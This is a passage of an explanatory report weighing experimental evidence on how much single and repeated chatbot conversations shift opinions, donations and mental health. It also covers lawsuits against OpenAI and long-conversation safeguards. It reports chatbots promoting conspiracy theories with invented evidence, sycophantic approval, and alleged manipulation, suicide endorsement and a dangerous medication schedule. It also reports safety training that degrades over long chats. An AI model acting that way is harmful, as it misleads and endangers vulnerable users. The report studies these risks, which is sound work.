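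The result applies to typed conversations with strangers. These fundraisers normally talk to people on their doorsteps, where they may be harder to refuse than in a typed chat. Donating part of an unexpected pound is also easier than setting up a monthly payment.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. The conversation had raised money at the time, but neither the fundraisers nor Claude had a detectable effect on this second donation.

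The same paper reports three experiments on political opinions, in which chatbots were also more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the chatbots to a similar length and speed, the chatbots did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, debaters could practise against a chatbot and see what it would have written in their place.

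Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured opinions again between five and ten months after the conversation, later than any previous study of this kind. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it persisted. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and almost a third of the participants did not return.

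As with conspiracy beliefs, politeness can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months, but nearly all of the change had disappeared.

### Deep canvassing

Some human conversations appear to have a more lasting effect. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested deep canvassing in Miami, where the county had just banned discrimination against transgender people. Campaigners knocked on voters' doors unannounced and talked to them for about ten minutes. They asked for the voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments from both sides, and asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different. Finally, they encouraged the voter to connect that experience to the lives of transgender people.

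The control group had a doorstep conversation about recycling. Broockman and Kalla hid the purpose of the study by presenting the questionnaires as part of a general opinion survey with dozens of unrelated questions, so voters had little reason to give answers that would please the campaigners. In most chatbot experiments, by contrast, participants rate the same statement again minutes after hearing the arguments.

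The conversation made voters' feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale. The voters were still more accepting than the control group after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months.

The effect on support for the anti-discrimination law was less clear. The groups did not differ in the first two surveys. From the third survey on, the researchers explained the word "transgender" in the question, and the voters who had discussed the subject were then more supportive. They were still more supportive after watching an advertisement against such laws.

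| Experiment | What changed | Immediate or first effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | Policy opinions | About 9 points | 36–42% left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Preference between candidates | 1.5 to 3.9 points among opponents | 26–34% left after more than a month |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, chatbots | Policy opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
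| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, Claude | Donation from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence | Not detectable after four and a half months |
| *Durably reducing transphobia* | Feelings towards transgender people | About 10 points | Still present after three months |

People may remember a conversation about their own lives longer than a stream of facts. The theory behind deep canvassing predicts this, because people should retain conclusions they reached themselves. The social-belonging exercise, in which students write about their own experience, relies on a similar idea.

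But the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. Feelings about a group of people may be more stable than opinions on a policy, and many of the Miami voters may never have thought much about the subject before. The Miami experiment was also small, with 501 voters across both groups. Broockman and Kalla say they can't be sure that taking another person's perspective caused the effect.

Chatbots instructed to use deep canvassing had a smaller immediate effect on opinions than those told simply to be persuasive. A method that changes opinions less at first could still have a larger effect after three months. Deep canvassing may also depend on a human listener, since telling a stranger at the door about a painful experience is different from typing it into a survey.

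In the Miami study, campaigners tried to reach 1,825 voters who had already answered a survey, and only about a quarter came to the door. This gives some idea of how hard it is to get people to listen without paying them for the conversation. According to Waldron, David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, sees a similar obstacle for political chatbots because they can only persuade people who choose to talk to them.

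## Whether longer or repeated use has a larger effect

Most of the effect of one political conversation faded within months, but chatbot users usually come back, and each new conversation could renew or add to the effect of the last. This is the most plausible argument for the repeated-exposure assumption. Testing it requires evidence of how the size of an effect changes with the length or number of exposures, which is called a dose-response relation.

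### One conversation or a month of them

The best evidence for the assumption that longer or repeated use has a larger effect comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

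The researchers studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants to be the user's friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 to push its replies in one direction. Adding it made the chatbot joke, confide and claim to have feelings, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They varied the strength to produce five versions. A computer assigned one version to each participant and decided whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could see their earlier conversations.

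| What the researchers compared | Effect after four weeks of conversations | Effect a month after one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship, warm or cold chatbot | 5.8 points | 1.3 points, not significant |
| Wish for AI companionship, personal or political topics | 7.5 points | 2.7 points, not significant |
| Belief that AI is conscious, warm or cold chatbot | 4.9 points | 0.9 points, not significant |

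The scales run from 0 to 100, and a positive number means a higher score with the warm chatbot or the personal topics.

At the end, participants could also spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% of the daily users did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of the one-time users, which implies that roughly 28% of the one-time users said goodbye.

The comparison within each column of the table is randomised. The columns come from two separate studies, though, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty. This may not matter much, because both samples came from the same pool of volunteers.

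Timing is a bigger problem, because the daily users answered the final questions at the end of their month of conversations, when the one-time users had not talked to the chatbot for a month. Perhaps one conversation had much the same effect at first, but the effect faded, as agency did after the ten-minute depression programmes. To find out, researchers would need to question some one-time users immediately and some daily users a month after they stopped.

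Some effects shrank with repetition. In the first conversation, people found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Their sadness at ending the conversations grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm chatbot produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one.

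Attachment peaked when the researchers applied the steering vector for warmth at half strength, and full strength put people off.

The evidence that repetition harms mental health is much weaker. After a month, the warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, and this gap did not appear after a single conversation. But the gap arose because the people who discussed politics did better than the one-time users, by 0.09, while those who discussed personal matters did no worse. (The paper gives a lopsided confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the 0.09 estimate, so one of these figures may be a misprint.) People who had a month of personal conversations may therefore have missed a benefit without being harmed.

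### Minutes that users chose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer more direct evidence of harm. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

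A computer assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, but it did not assign how many minutes they used the chatbot. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this doesn't account for events during the study. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also use the chatbot more often. The adjustment is even weaker for dependence because the researchers took the starting measurement after a week of use.

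The trial's randomised comparisons are less alarming. For the same amount of time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent.

Even these comparisons have a flaw, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. When researchers adjust for something the assignment changed, the groups they compare may no longer be alike.

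Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show the effect of a month of use compared with none. Average loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays and the season could explain these changes. A trial that assigned some people five minutes a day and others thirty would better test whether heavy use causes loneliness.

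### Longer programmes and more sessions

Clinical researchers have randomly assigned participants to interventions of different lengths, though only within a narrow range. *Longer Single-Session Interventions May Not Be Better* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports two such trials with paid online participants.

In the first study, 262 lonely adults took either a 23-minute programme or an eight-minute version that kept the main advice but dropped the writing exercises. The researchers expected the longer one to work better. Eight weeks later, loneliness had fallen by 7.1 points with the short version and 4.5 with the long one, on a scale from 20 to 80. The effect size was 0.22 in favour of the short version (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). This result gives no reason to think the extra 15 minutes helped, though the short version may not really be better.

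In the second trial, 1,145 adults with symptoms of depression took one of four versions of the behavioural activation programme that had helped teenagers in 2022. The versions lasted 15, 9, 5 or 3 minutes. After eight weeks, depression had fallen by 3.3 points with the 15-minute version and 3.0 points with the 3-minute version, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance.

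That does not establish that three minutes are as good as fifteen. The confidence interval includes an advantage of up to 0.24 for the longer version, which is more than the effect of the best programme in the depression megastudy. Kaveladze and colleagues also found after collecting the data that they had miscalculated how many participants they needed, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.29 or more.

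Neither trial had an untreated group, so the versions may have been equally ineffective, in which case their length would make no difference. People who learned about trout in the megastudy improved about as much as people in these two trials.

Trials that varied the number of sessions have also found little benefit from repetition. Kaveladze and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which three online sessions over three weeks reduced loneliness no more than one session did, although the single session did no better than an active control. Wright and colleagues found that children with phobias did as well after one long session of exposure as after ordinary weekly therapy.

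School programmes can be several times longer than most online single sessions, yet their average effects are similar. *Brief School-Based Interventions Targeting Student Mental Health or Well-Being* (Cohen, Ito and colleagues, 2024) combined 75 studies of programmes that took no more than four sessions or 240 minutes. The average effect on mental health or well-being was 0.18 up to a month afterwards, 0.15 up to six months and 0.10 up to a year. The 2022 trial also found an effect of 0.18 on depression three months after a single online session.

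A full course of therapy looks far more effective. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 409 trials, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues found that cognitive behavioural therapy had an average effect of 0.79 on depression, about eleven times the megastudy's average of 0.07. If the number of sessions explained this gap, that would strongly support the idea that large effects need repeated contact.

### Why effect sizes from separate trials can mislead

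Much of the gap probably has other causes. Many therapy trials use waiting lists as control groups, which are easier to outperform than the megastudy's control lesson about trout. Patients in therapy trials have usually sought help, and most see a human therapist. The older trials were also often small, so publication bias may have inflated their average effect.

Among young people, the gap is much smaller. In 2017, John Weisz and colleagues reviewed five decades of trials and found an average effect of 0.29 for psychological therapy on depression in children and teenagers. That same year, Schleider and Weisz found an average effect of 0.21 for single sessions, although that result was not statistically significant. Extra sessions may still help, but it is hard to tell how much from these two averages.

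The same problem affects comparisons between chatbots. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, tested Therabot, a language-model chatbot trained on therapy dialogues selected by experts. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot whenever they liked, with daily reminders for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

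According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Four weeks later, they were down 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the gap had not narrowed, whereas Overit's advantage had roughly halved within a month of its single conversation. But Therabot's users could keep talking to it after the reminders stopped, so the result does not show how long the benefit lasts without the chatbot.

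Therabot's advantage after four weeks was 3.5 points, ten times the average advantage in the megastudy on the same questionnaire after the same length of time. A month of use may do more than ten minutes, but other differences between the studies could explain some of the gap. The Therabot trial had a weaker control group, and its participants had answered advertisements for a study of mental health treatment. Staff also checked every reply after Therabot sent it, and intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

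A different comparison gives the opposite result. Dividing Therabot's 3.5 points by the spread of people's changes gives an effect size of about 0.58. The same method gives 0.70 for overit after one conversation. This doesn't show that one conversation about a breakup does more good than a month of therapy, because the two trials measured different kinds of distress in different people.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) asked participants to have nine conversations over three weeks with either a therapy chatbot or ChatGPT, while a third group only filled in questionnaires. The effects varied considerably with the questionnaire. On one depression scale, they were 0.47 for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT, but on another they were 0.25 and 0.12, and neither was significant. Only 39% of the therapy chatbot group and 62% of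 the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions.

None of these chatbot trials randomly assigned people to different numbers of sessions. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages, but one person sent a single message and another sent 1,557. Comparing heavy users with light ones would not show whether more use causes more improvement, because people who recover quickly may stop and people who find the chatbot helpful may continue.

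### Safeguards in long conversations

Longer use could also be more dangerous because the chatbot becomes less safe. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company published a blog post about its safeguards the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's admission in the post that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

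The admission is credible because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But it supports a narrower claim than the repeated-exposure assumption, because someone can have a long conversation with a chatbot, even hundreds of messages, on the first evening. Safeguards can also fail early. In the AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, the filter caught a few potentially harmful replies within 20 minutes.

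OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later training to help the model notice warning signs as they build up. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post does not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%.

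Some danger signs appear only across separate conversations. For example, a person might mention despair on Monday and ask an apparently harmless question on Thursday. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

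### Deaths and delusions in the lawsuits

Raine had used ChatGPT for about seven months. According to his parents' lawsuit, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. The parents accuse OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product.

In early 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that this case and others against OpenAI be handled together. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) thirteen. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged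 16 to 48, whose families are suing over their deaths.

These claims are still allegations. In August 2026, the judge approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The court's order, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), includes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The New York Times analysed the transcript in 2025 and reported that he had talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days. His use was extremely heavy, but it lasted less time than the trials by Kirk, Fang and their colleagues.

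In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits that it expects to join the coordinated cases. Two concern adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that they developed psychosis after ChatGPT manipulated them for several months and that they are now recovering.

The third concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. His father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the lawyers describes "months of philosophical conversations". If the father's description is accurate, this case fits the repeated-exposure assumption least well. It still involved more than one conversation, and no court has yet examined whether they caused his death.

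Other lawsuits concern what ChatGPT wrote at a critical moment. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports on a case that a Canadian woman filed in June 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes a daughter who turned to the chatbot on the night she died. Even if a last conversation contributed to a death, it is hard to separate its effect from that of any earlier ones.

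Bad medical advice has a clearer route to harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures. A chatbot can give such a schedule in a single reply, and someone who follows it could be seriously harmed without being attached to the chatbot or having used it for long.

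### Why the known cases involve long use

Most of the cases with a known length of use involved weeks or months of conversation. That does not show that short use is safe, because families, lawyers and journalists are more likely to discover the long cases.

Suppose a man with no previous interest in chatbots asks one about his debts, receives a reply that deepens his despair, and kills himself that night. His family may never open the app, and if they do, they will probably blame his years of money trouble rather than a page or two of text. A family that finds thousands of messages about death has a reason to suspect the chatbot and evidence to show a lawyer, and the long record also makes a better newspaper story.

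This distortion could be large. In a hypothetical example, chatbots seriously harm 1,000 people, half after one conversation and half after months of use. If someone notices and reports 20% of the long cases but only 1% of the short ones, the public record will contain 100 long cases and five short ones. About 95% of known cases would then involve long use, even though short use had done half the harm. The court cases aren't enough to tell whether the true share of harm from short use is near half, as in this example, or close to zero.

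The cases also do not establish that long use caused the harm. People who are becoming psychotic or suicidal may talk to a chatbot more because they are ill. More than a billion people use AI, so some heavy users would have a crisis in any month even if chatbots had no influence. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people use chatbots briefly and how many use them heavily, how ill each group was beforehand, and how many in each group later came to harm, including those whose families never looked at the conversations.

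## How much one chatbot conversation can change

The lawsuits can't show how often a single conversation does harm, so an estimate has to come from experiments. Most of these measured a benefit or a change of opinion, and each used its own scale, control group and follow-up. The table lists the main ones. Its petition figures come from the two British experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Numbers without a unit are effect sizes, and points are out of 100 unless the table gives another scale.

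| Study and session | Length | Outcome | Control | Immediate effect | Later effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaveladze and colleagues, average of twelve programmes | 10 minutes | Agency | Trout lesson | 0.21 | 0.08 after four weeks | Just under 40% |
| Kaveladze and colleagues, same programmes | 10 minutes | Depression | Trout lesson | Not measured | 0.07 after four weeks (best programme 0.15) | Unknown |
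| Menzel and colleagues, overit | 20 minutes | Breakup distress | Questionnaires only | 0.51 after one week | 0.24 after about five weeks | Just under half |
| Sharp and colleagues, ED ESSI | 30 minutes | Confidence in one's ability to change | Information sheets | 1.6 points out of 10 | 0.4 points after a month | About a quarter |
| Luettgau and colleagues, personal advice | 20 minutes | Well-being | Chat about hobbies | −0.09 | −0.02 after two to three weeks | None detectable |
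| Cheng and colleagues, approving chatbot | Eight replies | Feeling in the right | Disapproving chatbot | About 0.6 | Not measured | Unknown |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, debunking | 8 minutes | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Neutral chat | 16.8 points | Unchanged after two months | About 100% |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, promotion | 5 minutes | Belief in a conspiracy theory | None | 13.6 points | Not measured | Unknown |
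| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | 9 minutes | Policy opinion | No persuasive chat | About 9 points | 3 to 4 points after a month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several models | 14 minutes | Policy opinion | Neutral chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months | About 14% |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, petitions | 7 minutes | Signing | Neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | Not measured | Unknown |
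| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, Claude | 10 minutes | Gift from a £1 bonus | Neutral chat | 21.3 pence | Not detectable after four and a half months | None detectable |

The ED ESSI figures are changes within the chatbot group, but the control group's confidence hardly moved.

### Why most effects shrink

When researchers measured the same outcome twice, the later effect was usually smaller, partly because politeness wears off and people hear the other side again. In the breakup trial, the control group also partly caught up.

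Two effects did not shrink. Belief in debunked conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, and Mahjabin and Baten found the same effect on intellectual humility after two weeks (0.41) as immediately after the conversation. These effects may have lasted because people had learned something specific, such as how steel behaves in a fire or what a humble person does in an argument.

Trauma debriefing may be an exception, since its apparent harm grew over time, but that pattern depends on the burn trial, whose groups were unequal.

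### Why specific beliefs move further than mood

A chatbot arguing about a tax can raise a dozen facts relevant to the one statement participants then rate. A depression score also depends on participants' sleep, work and health, which a ten-minute conversation can hardly change.

Part of the contrast comes from the units, since 10 points out of 100 sounds like more than an effect size of 0.2. But some opinions move a long way even on a common scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (a 2026 field experiment) also tested one open conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view and moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.41), about five times the depression megastudy's average effect on depression. Support for the petitions in the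 second British experiment rose by only 0.15.

People's familiarity with the subject may also matter. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, reports that chatbots moved opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure by 10 points or more. The same research team's chatbots moved American voters' preferences between Trump and Harris by less than four points. Almost all voters must have known less about the ballot measure than about the two candidates.

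### How far the control group explains the differences

Overit's results look much stronger than those of the ten-minute depression programmes, but its control group only filled in questionnaires. Menzel and colleagues calculate a one-week effect of 0.70 and compare it with the average effect of 0.34 in a meta-analysis of 30 trials of phone-based programmes that included reappraisal. Overit may be unusually effective, or breakup distress may be unusually easy to relieve, but a weak control group in a small trial could also produce much of the gap.

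The relationship chatbot Amanda produced nearly the same results as a writing task, which is further reason to expect the conversation itself to add less than overit's figures suggest.

### Estimates for beliefs, self-view and behaviour

A chatbot that argues for one side will probably immediately move a specific belief by an average of 5 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence in this range is high because several large experiments on different subjects agree. Preferences between famous candidates move less, while undecided people talking to newer models have moved by up to 25 points. About 2 to 5 points of a change in political opinion are likely to remain after a month or more, though confidence in this estimate is moderate. Belief in a conspiracy theory may stay lower for months after a chatbot debunks it. Nobody has measured how long a false belief from a chatbot lasts.

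A reasonable estimate is that one chatbot conversation changes self-view and distress by 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations immediately and by 0 to 0.25 after a month. The effect after a month is probably nearer 0.1 when the comparison is with an active control. Confidence in these estimates is moderate for designed sessions and low for ordinary chats. The effect of about 0.6 on feeling in the right is above these ranges, but it comes from comparing approval with disapproval.

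A chatbot's effect on behaviour depends on how demanding the action is. If the action is quick and easy, a chatbot's request can raise the share of people who do it on the spot by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. Confidence in this estimate is high for paid participants. Besides the effect on signatures, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that more people left a donation with the campaign group instead of choosing another charity, by 11.3 percentage points in one experiment and 6.1 in the other.

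The best figure for actions over the following weeks is the 16-point gap in how many people reported following a chatbot's advice. Confidence is low because the true effect could be close to zero or larger than 16 points. Sessions with human staff or online exercises suggest that lasting changes are possible but small. A year after a short talk, heavy drinkers were drinking 8% less, and the belonging exercise raised full-time completion of the first year by about one percentage point. No experiment has tested whether a chatbot can talk someone into an act that is dangerous or requires a large sacrifice, and the petition results don't answer that question.

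### From clinical benefit to chatbot harm

In the clinical results, a ten-minute programme can reduce depression by 0.07 to 0.15. It takes four assumptions to infer from this that a bad conversation of the same length could increase depression by about as much.

One assumption in applying single-session research to chatbots is that an unscripted chat works like a designed session. A designed session keeps to its subject, but a chat about a bad day may drift to dinner recipes. The personal conversations in the advice trial had no detectable lasting effect on well-being, and Luettgau and colleagues found that adding instructions based on good therapeutic practice didn't detectably change that result.

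On average, an unscripted chat probably changes people less than a designed session does. A sycophantic chatbot may be an exception, because it keeps reinforcing what the user already thinks. A chat can also last five hours, much longer than a ten-minute programme.

The inference also assumes that a conversation can do about as much harm as good. There is decent evidence of this for beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a chatbot free to invent evidence promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. People seem to have little natural protection against false claims. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

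There is no such test for distress, because researchers can't ethically try to make unhappy people feel worse. Doing so might be easier than helping them, because someone who half believes "I am not enough" needs little persuading, whereas a helpful chatbot has to argue against the belief. It might also be harder, if friends and ordinary good days give the person reason to doubt what the chatbot wrote.

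If overit only sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, a harmful conversation of similar strength might delay recovery by just a few weeks, unless the person did something irreversible in the meantime.

Some harms have no corresponding benefit. For example, a bad schedule for stopping a medicine can be dangerous, and an effect size for mood doesn't measure that danger.

The assumption that paid volunteers resemble people in crisis is the weakest of the four. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation with members of the general public partly for ethical and safety reasons, and other trials excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts. In the megastudy, where everyone had symptoms of depression, Kaveladze and colleagues found that participants improved more if they started out expecting that their depression could change, and a person in despair may not expect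 that.

It isn't clear whether studies of ordinary volunteers understate or overstate the danger to more distressed people. Emotional debriefing seems to have been worst for the most distressed patients, which suggests that these studies understate it. But in the advice trial, people with the most serious problems were the least likely to follow the chatbot's advice, which suggests the opposite.

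Finally, the inference assumes that an average describes individuals. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much participants' belief in a theory would differ depending on whether a chatbot argued for or against it. The estimated difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 for the easiest quarter. In the overit trial, distress fell by 14.7 points among men who used the chatbot and by 7.4 among women who did, compared with 3.3 for men and 3.8 for women in the control group. However, the 14.7-point figure is based on only 21 men, and the researchers had not planned to compare men and women.

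Nobody can yet reliably identify the most susceptible people. Experienced chatbot users were more likely than others to follow personal advice, but frequent AI users were harder to persuade about conspiracy theories.

The clinical trials give a plausible estimate of how much a bad conversation affects an ordinary user's mood on average, but they don't show how much one conversation could affect a particular person.

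### A small shift across many people

A small average effect can still matter when many people are involved. Suppose distress scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and 5% of people are above the threshold where distress becomes harmful. That threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If a conversation made everyone slightly more distressed, the whole curve would shift upwards and more people would be above the threshold.

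| Shift in standard deviations | Source of the number | Share above the threshold | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Average of the ten-minute programmes after four weeks | 5.8% | About 8,000 |
| 0.15 | Best of those programmes after four weeks | 6.7% | About 17,000 |
| 0.26 | Overit after about five weeks | 8.3% | About 33,000 |

This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. All three numbers measure benefits, so it assumes that a conversation can do as much harm as these sessions did good. The third number also depends on a weak control group. Strictly, the calculation should use overit's effect size based on the spread of scores, which is 0.24 and gives a share of 8.0%.

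The extra people in the first row have hardly changed. On the megastudy's depression questionnaire, a shift of 0.07 is about a third of a point, so anyone who crosses the threshold because of it was already just below it. Counting them as newly harmed would exaggerate how much the conversation affected each of them.

Uneven effects would be more worrying. Suppose 7% of people, chosen at random, got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. The average shift would still be 0.07, but about 6.5% of people would now be above the threshold, and some of them would be much worse than before. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) mentions a similar possibility for growth mindset lessons. An average gain of 0.1 grade points could mean that a tenth of the students gained a whole point and the rest gained nothing.

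A rise from 5% to 5.8% would be hard to detect in an experiment. A trial would need roughly 13,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than fifty times the size of the advice trial's control group.

Funder and Ozer argue that psychologists dismiss small effects too readily. They prefer to compare an effect with familiar ones, using the correlation r, which is about half of d for small effects. Overit's d of 0.26 is an r of about 0.13, similar to the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose (0.11) or of ibuprofen and similar drugs on pain (0.14). The ten-minute programmes' d of 0.07 is an r of about 0.035, below the 0.05 that Funder and Ozer call very small for a single event. But they point out that a political consultant choosing between two television advertisements for an audience of 30 million should care about a difference of 0.05.

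Their argument depends on the effect being real. A sample of 400 people can't quite distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from zero, and distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 takes about 1,500 people. Small effects are also more likely to come entirely from a flaw in the experiment, such as participants guessing what the researchers hope for. Primbs and colleagues (2022), replying to a similar defence of small effects, warn that people could use it to declare any small effect important. The megastudy's 0.07 only just reached significance, so the effect in the first row of the table could be zero.

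### Small effects that repeat

Small effects can also build up in one person. Funder and Ozer borrow an example from baseball, where a player's skill correlates at only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat. Over the roughly 550 turns in a season, that is enough to separate good players from bad ones.

For chatbots, suppose that someone has the same kind of conversation every week and that each one has the same immediate effect. Suppose also that 40% of the effect remains after four weeks, as it roughly did when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on political opinions. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every week, then the share left after one week is

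r = 0.4^(1/4) ≈ 0.795.

Straight after the latest conversation, the total is that conversation's full effect plus what remains of all the earlier ones:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r) ≈ 4.9.

After four weekly conversations, the total effect is about 2.9 times that of one conversation. It reaches 4.4 times after ten and levels off near 4.9. If the effects didn't decay, the total would keep growing and reach 52 times after a year of weekly conversations.

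This calculation is also only an illustration. An opinion shift of 9 points multiplied by 4.9 is 44 points, more than many people can move on a 100-point scale. With daily conversations, the same formula levels off at about 31 times the effect of one conversation, or 280 points, which is impossible on that scale. Later conversations must therefore eventually have smaller effects than the first.

The decay may not follow such a simple curve either. If opinions kept losing 60% of the change every four weeks, practically nothing would be left after ten months, yet Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues still found about 14% after five to ten months. If 14% of each change were permanent and the rest faded fast enough to leave 40% of the original change after four weeks, the combined effect of repeated conversations would keep growing slowly without levelling off. After a year it would be about 10.6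 times the effect of one conversation. The 14% and 40% figures come from different experiments, and nobody knows whether the 14% would last.

It is not yet known whether effects add up. Funder and Ozer note that people often respond less to something as they get used to it, but that in other cases an early advantage makes later ones larger. Chatbot experiments have found some of both. Over the month-long companionship trial, the warm chatbot became less engaging relative to the cold one. In *Tailored to you*, people became slightly more inclined over the five sessions to take the chatbot's advice (effect size 0.08).

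The experiment on eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion tested repetition outside a survey, and its results suggest that small effects don't readily add up. After eight weeks of covert persuasion and a final conversation, participants' opinions had shifted by 0.31 standard deviations less than those of people who had a single open conversation. The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36, so the eight weeks seem to have shifted them by only about 0.05.

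That may be because each covert attempt had a weak effect, not because the effects failed to accumulate. Under the assumptions of the weekly example, eight conversations have 4.1 times the effect of one, so a total effect of 0.05 would mean that each had an effect of only about 0.01. Open arguments repeated every week might still have a much larger total effect.

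## Rules and safety tests that assume repeated exposure

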